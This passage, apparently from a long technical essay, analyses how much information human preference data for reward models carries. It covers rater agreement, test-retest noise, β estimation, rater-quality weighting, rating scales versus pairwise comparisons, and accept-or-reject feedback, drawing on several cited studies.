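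The assumption of even odds matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. In one check of the test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. The formula would give at least 0.91 bits. But each annotator gave the same verdict on almost every item, so they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance. An answer that predictable has an entropy of about 0.09 bits and can't carry more information than that. Researchers often report κ, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When both answers are equally common, κ equals 2a − 1, the upper end of the range in bits.

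### Agreement about language-model outputs

Raters can be almost noiseless when questions have factual answers. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, people gave pass or fail verdicts on objective criteria, such as whether a computed value was within tolerance. They agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% expected by chance. About 70% of the criteria were met, so a verdict had 0.88 bits of entropy, nearly all of it information about the work.

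Preferences are much noisier. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts judge 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with at least three experts per pair. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of models on tasks from real occupations, had professionals compare finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of language-model responses and compared its result with a range of 60% to 75%, which corresponds to 0.15 to 0.40 bits if all pairs are equally hard.

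| Study | Agreement between people | Bits if all pairs are equally hard | Bits if pairs are either certain or coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 73% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| *TaP*, responses | almost 80% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| *GDPval*, professional work | 71% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Lv and colleagues, research reports | 71.4% | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Agreement depends on the pairs being compared as well as the raters. Lv and colleagues kept the two best reports for each question because they thought a model would learn less from obviously unequal pairs. Low agreement doesn't always mean that raters rushed. The experts in *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and each comparison still carried less than half a bit under these assumptions.

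A small difference in agreement can mean a larger difference in information. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, the experts would be right 82% of the time and the grader 75%. An expert's verdict would then carry 0.33 bits, and the grader's 0.18.

A developer needs more than three raters per pair to find out where a dataset lies between the two extremes. With three, the share of unanimous verdicts depends only on the average of x, as pairwise agreement does. In the data from Lv and colleagues, 57.8% of verdicts were unanimous, close to the 57.1% that the agreement rate implies at either extreme. With four raters, the unanimous share would differ slightly between the extremes, at 47% and 50%. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) is much better suited to the question because all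 100 annotators judged each of 400 pairs of answers. If all pairs were equally hard and agreement were 71.4%, votes would split about 83 to 17 on every pair. At the other extreme, with the same agreement, 43% of the pairs would be unanimous and the rest would split about evenly.

Mistakes that raters share raise agreement without adding information. Two people who always pick the longer response agree every time, but if length is unrelated to quality, their answers carry no information about which response is better. The conversion assumes that people have the same preferences, are equally accurate and err independently. Under those assumptions, if people agree with each other 80% of the time, even a model that never erred would agree with each of them only 88.7% of the time. Agreement between people and language models in *TaP* reached 90.33%, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions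 fails. Some people may have been more accurate than others, or people and models may have made the same mistakes.

### The same person asked twice

Asking the same person twice avoids differences in taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of them. If all pairs were equally hard, that implies an accuracy of 80% and 0.28 bits per answer about the person's own preference; the upper figure is 0.36 bits. With only 75 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.11 to 0.46 bits, and it would be wider if it allowed for differences between the ten people. The estimate may also be too low because some answers changed to "about the same".

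The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. They found the "slightly better" answers so inconsistent that they tested their models only on the "much better" ones, which left 291 of 673 stated preferences. By the same conversion, a "much better" answer carries 0.38 bits and a "slightly better" answer 0.13, so the 382 discarded answers would have held almost a third of the information. A model could use them by giving them less weight, if it had a good estimate of how noisy they were.

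Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how similar prompts were using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as a list of numbers. For prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, they compared scores from the same annotator and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

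| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of scores | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates don't measure rater noise alone, because many of the questions differed. People in PRISM were scoring responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, though 135 had identical prompts. In 44 of those 65 pairs, the same model wrote both responses, and the scores differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these pairs for their inconsistency, so the pairs show how large such changes can be but not how common they are. Some of the changes may also be reasonable, since "You're welcome!" may deserve different scores after different conversations.

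In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that one prompt was more harmful in four of the pairs, so a careful annotator should score the two differently. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of 281 observations and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for dangerous manipulation of a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. These three pairs are better evidence of noise, but even their two prompts are not always the same question. In one pair, the first prompt asks which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives, and the second asks where the bank's chief executive went to college.

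Ghafouri and colleagues set the threshold at 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of an annotator's score changes. If changes were normally distributed around zero, 32% of them would exceed one standard deviation however noisy the annotators were. The size of the standard deviation is therefore a better measure of noise than the share of changes above it.

Noise that favours one answer would be harder to average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But high scores could also produce apparent consistency, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100, the top of the scale, has little room to be inconsistent.

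### Noise and differences of taste

Agreement between people falls when their answers are noisy, but it also falls when they want different things. Suppose two people truly prefer the same response in a share t of pairs, and each reports their own preference with accuracy p. Then

a = (1 + (2t − 1)(2p − 1)²)/2.

An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with quite different combinations of noise and taste. The table assumes that all pairs are equally hard.

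| Pairs on which two people truly prefer the same response | Accuracy about one's own preference | Bits about one's own preference | Bits about the other person's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.9% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 87.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 93.8% | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 73% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the raters make no mistakes, so each answer carries a full bit about the person who gave it. This would be excellent data for a personalised model, but a developer who wants one reward model for everybody would still learn little from each answer about what the next person prefers.

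To separate the two causes, the developer can ask some people the same question twice. A person's two answers agree with probability (1 + (2p − 1)²)/2, whatever other people prefer. If people agree with themselves 85% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, two people truly prefer the same response in about 83% of pairs, and each answer carries 0.59 bits about the preference of the person who gave it.

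*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures both how consistent annotators are with themselves and how much they agree with each other, though for similarity instead of preference. Annotators rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again, in reverse order, after a substantial delay. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable. But agreement between annotators was only 0.373 for overall similarity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.606 for similarity of form. The annotators seem to have interpreted "similar" differently, with each applying their own interpretation consistently.

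### What repeated answers leave in place

Repetition cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. If each score has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.2, a thousand scores reduce the variance no more than five independent ones would.

Stable habits can even look like stable preferences. Suppose someone finds two responses equally good but picks the one shown first 80% of the time. If they see the pair twice in the same order, they will repeat their choice 68% of the time, as often as the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. Reversing the order the second time lowers the figure to 32%, which reveals the habit.

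People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Suppose a labeler who is right 75% of the time remembers 40% of their answers and judges the other pairs afresh. They will agree with themselves 77.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, and the conversion will give an accuracy of 87% and 0.44 bits instead of the true 0.19. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hid the earlier choices and waited three days, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it, because the participants were reading responses to their own questions and could have recognised them.

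### Estimating β from a known reward

An agreement rate describes accuracy on one set of pairs. To predict accuracy on pairs with other gaps, a developer needs β, and to estimate β they need to know some of the gaps. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, solve this by giving people a reward function, asking them to answer as if it were their own, and choosing the β that makes their answers most probable. If every pair had a known gap of Δ and people were right with frequency p, the estimate would be ln(p/(1 − p))/Δ. Someone who is right 75% of the time at a gap of 2 points would have a β of 0.55 per point.

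In simulations on a grid whose coloured cells had different values, the researchers fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. The robot then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward function. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better inferences than a default of 1 and worked about as well as the true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low.

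Log loss shows why. Suppose an observer starts with even odds about which of two options is better, and the true value of βΔ is 1, so the rater picks the better option 73.1% of the time.

| Assumed β, relative to the true one | Observer's confidence after an answer | Average log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 56.2% | 0.928 |
| One half | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| Correct | 73.1% | 0.840 |
| Double | 88.1% | 0.959 |
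| Four times | 98.2% | 1.578 |

An observer who underestimates β wastes some information but still loses less than the one bit they would lose by ignoring the answer. Overestimating β makes them treat mistakes as strong evidence, and the loss has no upper limit. In a related result, Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−β × the reward the person gave up). An observer who assumes a higher β therefore rules out the true reward function faster.

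They also claim, too strongly, that if the person never errs, the true reward function remains a best-fitting one whatever β the observer assumes. Suppose the true gap in reward between two options is 1, and an alternative reward function puts it at 3. At an assumed β of 1, the person chooses the better option with probability 73.1% under the true function and 95.3% under the alternative, so the alternative fits better. An observer who assumes any positive β will still judge correctly which option is better. Underestimating β is therefore fairly safe when only the order matters, but it exaggerates the gaps. In one simulation, underestimating how reliable people were at comparisons also led a robot to ask for less useful kinds of feedback.

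Twenty answers are too few to estimate β precisely from comparisons. Even at the most favourable gap, where βΔ is about 2.4, the standard error would be about 34% of β. There is also an 18% chance that all 20 answers will be right, which would make the best-fitting β infinite, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. A developer can avoid an infinite estimate by starting from a prior that makes very high values unlikely.

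Fitting β can compensate for some biases but not others. For simulated people who were short-sighted, the best β was similar across reward functions, and fitting it reduced the robot's losses. For simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen, the best β varied more, and fitting it did no better than using the default. With seven real people, fitting β helped where the task was hard but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. They were pursuing a score on a grid, though, and people who easily apply a stated rule may be much less consistent about their own tastes. A β measured this way may therefore be too high for preference data.

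### Estimating the quality of each rater

One β for everybody also hides differences between people, which were sixfold in the experiment with rotated bars. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, estimate each rater's reliability without a known reward. In their model, a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

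P(first option wins) = q σ(βΔ) + (1 − q)/2.

If a rater judges a comparison with probability q and otherwise flips a coin, their accuracy can't exceed (1 + q)/2, however wide the quality gap between the two responses. With q = 0.8, accuracy is at most 90%, and a comparison can carry at most 0.531 bits. An observer can't distinguish a low q from a small gap using one pair, but can with many pairs, because a rater with a low q also makes mistakes on pairs that almost everyone else finds easy.

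The method, called BBQ, alternates between two steps. It first uses the current scores to calculate the probability that each answer was a real judgement. For a rater with q = 0.8, that probability is 88% if the Bradley-Terry part of the model gave the answer a 90% chance, and 44% if it gave the answer a 10% chance. It then uses these probabilities as weights to update the scores and each rater's q, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

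An observer can learn much more from each answer by knowing which raters are reliable. An agreement rate of 73% could arise if 68% of the raters were always right and the others always guessed. An observer who could tell the two groups apart would get an average of 0.68 bits per answer about which option is better, compared with 0.36 for one who couldn't. The 0.68 figure is above the earlier upper figure of 0.46 because that range assumed equally accurate raters.

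Aczel and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of compressed images by raters, only some of whom had been screened for quality. They resampled the data many times and counted how often each method ranked the same item first as it did on the full dataset.

| Raters | Ordinary Bayesian Bradley-Terry | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 61.9% |
| Both | 75.1% | 99.3% |

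This measures stability, and a stable method can still be wrong. Including the original image among the options provides a check on accuracy. With the unscreened raters' full data, BBQ correctly ranked the original first and the ordinary model did not. The rest of the ranking changed little. With both groups of raters, the rank correlation with the full-data ranking was 0.927 for BBQ and 0.924 for the ordinary model.

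BBQ needs several raters and enough answers from each. A rater who always guesses should agree with a correct ranking 50% of the time, and should be easy to tell apart from a rater with 84% accuracy after 40 comparisons. Telling 84% from 80% would take many hundreds of comparisons. The model also assumes that answers are independent, so it can't detect a mistake that most raters share.

The method's estimate of a rater's reliability is based on how well they fit the common scores, so it may count an unusual taste as guessing. This risk is small when people judge how closely an image resembles the original, but larger when they judge advice or political neutrality. Some of the unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. Someone who consistently prefers what others reject reveals a lot about their own preferences, but because q can't be negative, the model can only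 treat their answers as coin flips.

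## How much of a rating's larger answer set survives the noise

The losses measured so far mostly concern answers with two possible values. A developer could ask for a grade or a score instead. A comparison has at most one bit of entropy, while an answer on a five-point scale can have up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits and a score out of 100 up to about 6.6. But some of that entropy comes from the rater's noise, and when the options are close in quality, nearly all of it does.

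### Graded comparisons of close options

In a graded comparison, the rater states which option is better and by how much, on a scale of k points. Suppose they sense the utility gap plus logistic noise, as a Bradley-Terry chooser does, and report which of k ranges the total falls in. Suppose also that the ranges make all k answers equally likely when the options are equally good. On a five-point scale, the rater then answers "about equal" if the total is within 0.41 temperatures of zero, "slightly better" if it is 0.41 to 1.39 away, and "much better" if it is farther.

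To find the Fisher information about a small gap, we need to know how fast each answer's probability changes as the gap widens. At a boundary with a fraction u of the totals below it, the logistic density is βu(1 − u). The jth range runs from u = (j − 1)/k to u = j/k. As the gap widens, this range gains probability across its lower boundary and loses it across its upper one, so its probability changes at the rate

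(β/k) × (2j − 1 − k)/k.

Squaring this rate, dividing by the answer's probability of 1/k and adding up all k answers gives

Fisher information about Δ = β²(1 − 1/k²)/3.

For k = 2 this is β²/4, the maximum for an ordinary comparison. The table's last two columns show the information as a share of what an unlimited scale would provide, first for logistic noise and then for Gaussian noise.

| Points on the scale | Nominal bits | Fisher information, logistic noise | Share, logistic noise | Share, Gaussian noise |
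|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.250β² | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.296β² | 89% | 79% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.320β² | 96% | 90% |
| 7 | 2.81 | 0.327β² | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.330β² | 99% | 96% |
| Unlimited | No limit | 0.333β² | 100% | 100% |

A five-point scale's nominal advantage over a two-option answer is 2.32 bits to 1, but rater noise shrinks it to 1.28 to 1. Fisher information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so the remaining advantage disappears if using the finer scale makes the rater about 13% noisier (1.13² ≈ 1.28). Even a scale with unlimited points loses its advantage at about 15% more noise. Going from five points to 100 adds 4.3 nominal bits but only 4% more information.

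Mutual information gives a similar result. If the gap is equally likely to be half a temperature in either direction, a comparison carries 0.044 bits of information about the direction, and a five-point answer carries 0.055 bits. The other 2.27 bits of the five-point answer's entropy are noise.

With Gaussian noise, a two-point answer loses more information. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that any one-bit message about a reading with noise variance σ² has a Fisher information of at most 2/(πσ²), while the full reading has 1/σ². An estimate from one-bit messages therefore needs at least π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many readings for the same accuracy. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) describes this factor as a loss of 1.96 decibels, long known to engineers. Under Gaussian noise, a five-point answer has 1.41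 times the information of a two-point answer, and 19% more noise removes that advantage.

Medical statisticians use the logistic version to plan trials whose outcomes fall into ordered categories, such as death, hospital care and recovery. White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, describe a formula that John Whitehead published in 1993. It makes the required number of patients inversely proportional to

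1 − Σpᵢ³,

where pᵢ is the share of patients in category i. With k equal categories this is 1 − 1/k², as in the derivation above. Whitehead's formula also covers unequal categories, which matters for ratings because people rarely use every point on a scale equally often.

The derivation assumes that the rater has a finely graded impression and that the answer format only rounds it. Under rational inattention, a rater may have no reason to form such an impression. If they judge only which option is better and then pick a grade at random, the grade adds no information.

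### When a finer scale carries much more

When gaps are wide enough for a comparison to give nearly its maximum of one bit, a finer scale can still distinguish wide gaps from very wide ones. In the next table, the gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between −B and B, and all five graded answers are equally common overall.

| βB | Comparison (bits) | Five-point answer (bits) | Unlimited scale (bits) | Five-point answer relative to comparison |
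|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.248 | 0.261 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.539 | 0.835 | 0.911 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.763 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 1.85 | 2.56 | 2.10 |

When gaps are wide, a five-point rating can carry more information than a comparison even if the rater is twice as noisy. At βB = 10, a comparison carries 0.763 bits. Doubling the noise lowers the effective βB to 5, where a five-point rating still carries 0.835 bits.

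Most preference data probably belongs near the top of this table. In the summary study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies a βB of about 3.5 if gaps are evenly spread. A five-point answer would then carry about 1.4 times as much information as a comparison. For a graded answer to carry Nixon's figure of 2 bits, βB would have to be almost 30, and raters would almost never disagree about which option was better.

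The extra information in a rating at wide gaps concerns the size of the gap, so it is less useful to a developer who only wants to know which option is better. If the gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2 temperatures, a comparison carries 0.473 bits about the order and a five-point rating carries 0.537, or 13% more. At wider gaps, both amounts approach one bit.

Research on one-bit receivers and on survey scales also finds that coarse answers lose more information when signals are strong. *DOA Parameter Estimation with 1-bit Quantization* (2016) describes the 1.96-decibel loss for weak signals as moderate and the loss at medium strengths as more pronounced. In *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021) calculate how precisely a survey can estimate the effect of a variable on an ordered response. In one of their models, a standard normal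 variable shifts the response by 1.5 temperatures per standard deviation. When all answers are equally common, moving from three points to five reduces the variance of the estimate by 21%, and moving from five to twenty reduces it by another 17%. The small-gap formula predicts 7% and 4%. Across their models, the gains are usually considerable up to seven points and marginal beyond ten.

Their general argument for finer scales, that finer divisions make each answer rarer and rarer answers carry more information, is weaker than these calculations. How much an answer reveals about a preference depends on how much the preference affects the answer's probability. If someone rolled a die to choose between neighbouring grades, each answer would be rarer but would reveal no more about what the person valued.

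Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, measured this for recommender systems by calculating the mutual information between two ratings that the same person gave the same item. If the person's preference has not changed and the errors in the two ratings are independent, this mutual information is a lower bound on the information that one rating carries about the preference, by the data processing inequality.

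| Points on the scale | Nominal bits | Measured lower bound (bits) | Share of nominal bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.423 | 42% |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.825 | 32% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.813 | 24% |

By this measure, the six-point scale carried nearly twice as much information as the two-point scale, but going from six points to ten added nothing. A rating probably carries more information about the underlying preference than these figures suggest, because the second rating is noisy too. If people either liked or disliked each item, with both equally common, 0.423 bits between two ratings would mean 0.62 bits between one rating and the preference. If the data pools people with different rating habits, though, someone who always gives high scores also raises the measured figure while revealing little about individual items.

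Finer scales take longer to use. Combining these results with timings from another study, Kluver and colleagues estimated that the two-point scale yields 0.108 bits per second and the ten-point scale 0.188. These figures imply about 3.9 and 4.3 seconds per rating, so the extra information far outweighed the extra time. That may not hold for long chatbot responses, where reading takes most of the time in either format.

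### Ratings of one option at a time

An absolute rating scores one option on its own. The rater has to place the option on a scale as well as judge it, which adds sources of error that a comparison avoids. For example, one person's 7 may be another's 5. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) lists personal biases, biases that change over time, and tendencies to give inflated or conservative scores.

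Suppose each score is the option's utility plus the rater's personal offset plus fresh noise with standard deviation σc. If every score comes from a different person, the offsets add to the noise. Offsets that vary as much as the noise double the variance and halve the Fisher information. If each person scores several options, the developer can subtract that person's average, which removes the offset but also loses some information about the options. In a balanced design with many options, where each person scores m of them, 1 − 1/m of the information that the scores would give without offsets remains. That is 80% for five options per person and 50% for two, where only the difference between the two scores is useful.

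Subtracting an average does not remove drift. Suppose a rater's offset takes a small random step after every score, with a standard deviation of 0.2σc. After 50 scores, the accumulated steps have a variance of 50 × 0.04σc² = 2σc². Fresh noise in the two scores adds the same variance to their difference, so drift doubles the variance of a difference between scores 50 items apart. In a comparison, the rater judges both options together, so a general shift towards leniency does not affect the answer.

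People can also use the scale unevenly. Suppose 60% of scores are 5 out of 5, 30% are 4, and the remaining three points account for 5%, 3% and 2%. The entropy falls to 1.44 bits, from 2.32 when all five scores are equally common. Whitehead's formula gives a Fisher information of 0.252β² about a small difference in quality, where β now describes how strongly the score follows quality. This is almost the same as the 0.25β² from a yes-or-no question that splits the options evenly.

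### Which noise level decides the matter

A finer answer with more noise can be better or worse than a coarse answer with less. Shah and colleagues compare the two for a developer who wants to estimate the utilities of d items from n answers. The developer either collects n/d ratings of each item or has raters compare every pair equally often. Both kinds of answer have Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σc for one rating and σ for the gap between two items in one comparison, so the comparison model is Thurstone's.

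They look at the minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can guarantee. For ratings, the mean squared error per item is

dσc²/n.

For comparisons, the theorem places it between two limits:

0.0008κ × dσ²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ²/n, with κ = Φ(B/σ)(1 − Φ(B/σ)).

Here B is the widest possible utility gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem requires n to be large and the developer to know B and σ.

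Both errors are proportional to d/n, so neither collecting more answers nor adding more items changes which format is better. If b is the unknown constant between the two limits, comparisons are better when bσ² < σc² and ratings are better when bσ² > σc². The theorem rules out an ever larger advantage for ratings as the data grows, even though each rating can take many values.

The constants are too loose to settle most practical cases.

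| B/σ | Limits on the constant b | Comparisons certainly better if σc is above | Ratings certainly better if σc is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.0002 to 80 | 8.9σ | 0.014σ |
| 1 | 0.0001 to 280 | 17σ | 0.010σ |
| 2 | 0.00002 to 10,100 | 101σ | 0.004σ |

Even in the first row, the theorem is inconclusive unless one format is many times noisier than the other. Shah and colleagues (2015) extend the result to a wider class of models and leave the exact boundary to future work.

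For small gaps and large samples, the Fisher information gives a much sharper estimate. Each item takes part in 2n/d comparisons, and each comparison is worth a reading of the gap with variance πσ²/2. With many items, the error per item is therefore about

(πσ²/2) ÷ (2n/d) = 0.785 × dσ²/n.

b is about 0.785, well inside the theorem's limits, and comparisons are better when σ is less than about 1.13σc. With 100 items and 10,000 answers, the standard error per item is about 0.10σc for ratings and 0.088σ for comparisons.

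Whether ratings or comparisons are better depends on how people compare. If someone privately rates each option, with independent errors, and then names the one with the higher rating, their comparison noise is √2 σc = 1.41σc. Ratings are then better, and comparisons need 1.57 times as many answers to match them. Comparisons are better only if judging the options side by side is at least 20% less noisy than subtracting one private rating from another. If the ratings use only five equally common points, 16% is enough.

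In experiments by Shah and colleagues, comparisons that people made directly were usually more accurate than comparisons derived from their scores. Anyone can convert two scores into a comparison, as they point out, but the data processing inequality guarantees that the scores carry at least as much information as the comparison only if the comparison is a function of those same noisy scores. Whether people compare more accurately than they rate is therefore an empirical question.

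Personal offsets can reverse the result even without such an improvement. The rating model in the theorem has no offsets, so a developer who collects one score per person must count them as part of σc. If the offsets vary more than about three quarters as much as the noise within a person, comparisons do better, even when raters compare options only by subtracting their private ratings. Comparisons still do better if each person scores two options and the developer removes the offset. With three or more options per person, ratings do better again, provided the offsets don't drift.

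These calculations count a comparison and a rating as one answer each, although the rater must read two options to compare and only one to rate. They also concern small gaps in quality. As B grows relative to σ, the theorem's upper limit on the error from comparisons rises steeply, while the error from ratings doesn't depend on B. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from comparisons grows without bound if the qualities can be arbitrarily far apart, because the developer must then estimate probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Choosing pairs that are closer in quality can avoid much of this problem.

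The error also depends on which pairs raters compare. If they compare each item only with its two neighbours in a chain, errors accumulate along the chain. With 100 items and small gaps between them, the total squared error is about 34 times as large as when raters compare every pair equally often. Shah and colleagues show that a chain is always a poor design when there are many items, while comparing every item with one central item brings the error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Ratings don't need these links between items if all raters use the scale in the same way.

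Shah and colleagues model graded comparisons with a rater who reports the gap between two items plus Gaussian noise. They conjecture that the error of ordinary comparisons depends in the same way on the number of items, the number of answers and the choice of pairs. If so, the constant and the noise would also determine whether graded or ordinary comparisons have the smaller error.

### Accept-or-reject answers

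When someone accepts or rejects an output, they give it a two-point rating against a threshold of their own. If u is the output's utility, c is the threshold and the noise is logistic, they accept with probability

q = σ(β(u − c)),

where σ( ) is again the logistic function. The Fisher information about u is β²q(1 − q), as for a comparison, so it is highest when the person accepts half of the outputs.

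Many systems produce outputs that people usually accept. If someone accepts 90% of them, the entropy of an answer is 0.469 bits, so an answer can't carry more information than that even without noise. The Fisher information about an output near the typical quality is 0.09β², compared with 0.25β² at an even split, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many answers for the same accuracy. A rejection gives nine times as much evidence about the output's utility as an acceptance does, so most of the information comes from the rejections, even though they are rare.

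Accept-or-reject answers are a poor way to find out which of two outputs is better. When one person judges both outputs and accepts about half of such outputs, the two answers together give half as much Fisher information about a small gap between them as one direct comparison at the same β. If the person accepts 90% of such outputs, the two answers give only 18% as much. If a different person judges each output, any difference between their thresholds adds more error.

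Unlike comparisons, these answers relate an output to a standard. Someone who prefers the first of two drafts may consider both unusable, and comparing more drafts wouldn't reveal this unless one of the options represented the standard. When someone rejects a draft, the developer still can't tell whether the draft is poor or the person's standard is high without further evidence, such as the same person's verdict on an output of known quality.

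Adding a third answer can recover much of the lost information if it divides the common category. Suppose the person marks half of the accepted outputs as "excellent", so that 45% are excellent, 45% acceptable and 10% rejected. The Fisher information triples, from 0.09β² to 0.27β², by Whitehead's formula. Dividing the rejections into "bad" and "very bad" instead would add only 0.3%.

White and colleagues give a medical example with the same pattern. A trial in which 40% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients have a bad outcome needs 216 patients for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Separating the worst 1% of outcomes in the untreated group from the other bad ones leaves the required number at 216, but splitting the healthy category in half reduces it to 154. They warn that the result may then mostly reflect differences within the healthy category, and a treatment that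 only improves mild cases may wrongly appear to prevent severe ones. A developer who divides accepted outputs into acceptable and excellent faces a similar risk if raters award "excellent" for style and reject outputs for serious errors.

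## Experiments that compare ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

If people compared things by first scoring them, ratings would always carry at least as much information as comparisons, because scores can be sorted into an order. Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

People may judge which of two things is larger without scoring either. For example, someone who sees two circles in identical boxes can notice that one comes closer to the edges without estimating what percentage of its box it fills. Any error they would have made in that estimate then doesn't affect the comparison.

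### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

The researchers gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person either a version that asked for numbers or one that showed items in pairs and asked which number was larger. They turned the numbers into orderings by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error. The tasks on product taglines and search result relevance have no right answers, so their error is how often people disagreed with each other.

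| Task | Error, order asked directly | Error, order taken from ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings | Implied reduction in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s | 6% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s | 41% |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s | 60% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s | 15% |
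| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s | 89% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s | 41% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s | 14% |

Direct comparisons had lower error than estimates in all seven tasks. The difference was largest for distances, where the order of two estimates identified the greater distance barely more often than chance. To an observer who can't tell easy pairs from hard ones, that order gave about 0.005 bits of information, while a direct answer gave 0.34 bits. People also finished the comparison version in 27% to 73% of the time the estimation version took. These times are for whole tasks, and the two versions may have required different numbers of answers, so they don't show the time per answer.

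The last column gives estimates of how much less noisy a direct comparison was than subtracting one rating from another. These assume Gaussian noise, the same gap in every pair and, for taglines and relevance, that people have the same tastes. For close items, a comparison gives more information than a rating only if this reduction is at least about 20%. By that standard, comparisons did better on circles, spelling, distances and pitch, while ratings did better on taglines, ages and relevance.

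Taglines and relevance are the two tasks most like preference feedback, so the experiment is weaker evidence for comparing language-model outputs than its seven wins out of seven suggest. But the estimates are rough, partly because differences of taste add disagreement to both formats and hide part of any reduction in noise. The method also takes each order from one person's ratings, which cancels the personal offsets that would add noise to ratings pooled from different people. For spelling and distances, error rates near 50% make the estimated noise very sensitive to small changes.

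Shah and colleagues also used the ratings as numbers and checked how well each format recovered the true values in the three tasks that had right answers and suitable data. In each of 100 runs, they drew five people from each version of the task and fitted a Gaussian model to the ratings and Thurstone's model to the comparisons. The last two columns below convert their rank correlations into approximate shares of pairs in the right order.

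| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Pairs in the right order, comparisons | Pairs in the right order, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 64% | 56% |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 77% | 54% |
| Pitch | 0.444 | 0.508 | 76% | 65% |

Ratings beat comparisons only on squared error for spelling, by 0.008. This is close to a tie, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings. The difference for pitch is also small relative to the spread, so comparisons clearly beat ratings on squared error only for distances.

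The scoring favoured comparisons in one respect, because the researchers rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error. Some rescaling was necessary because comparisons provide no scale of their own. But it discards information that only ratings can provide, such as whether two cities are 300 or 3,000 miles apart.

### The ceiling on absolute judgement

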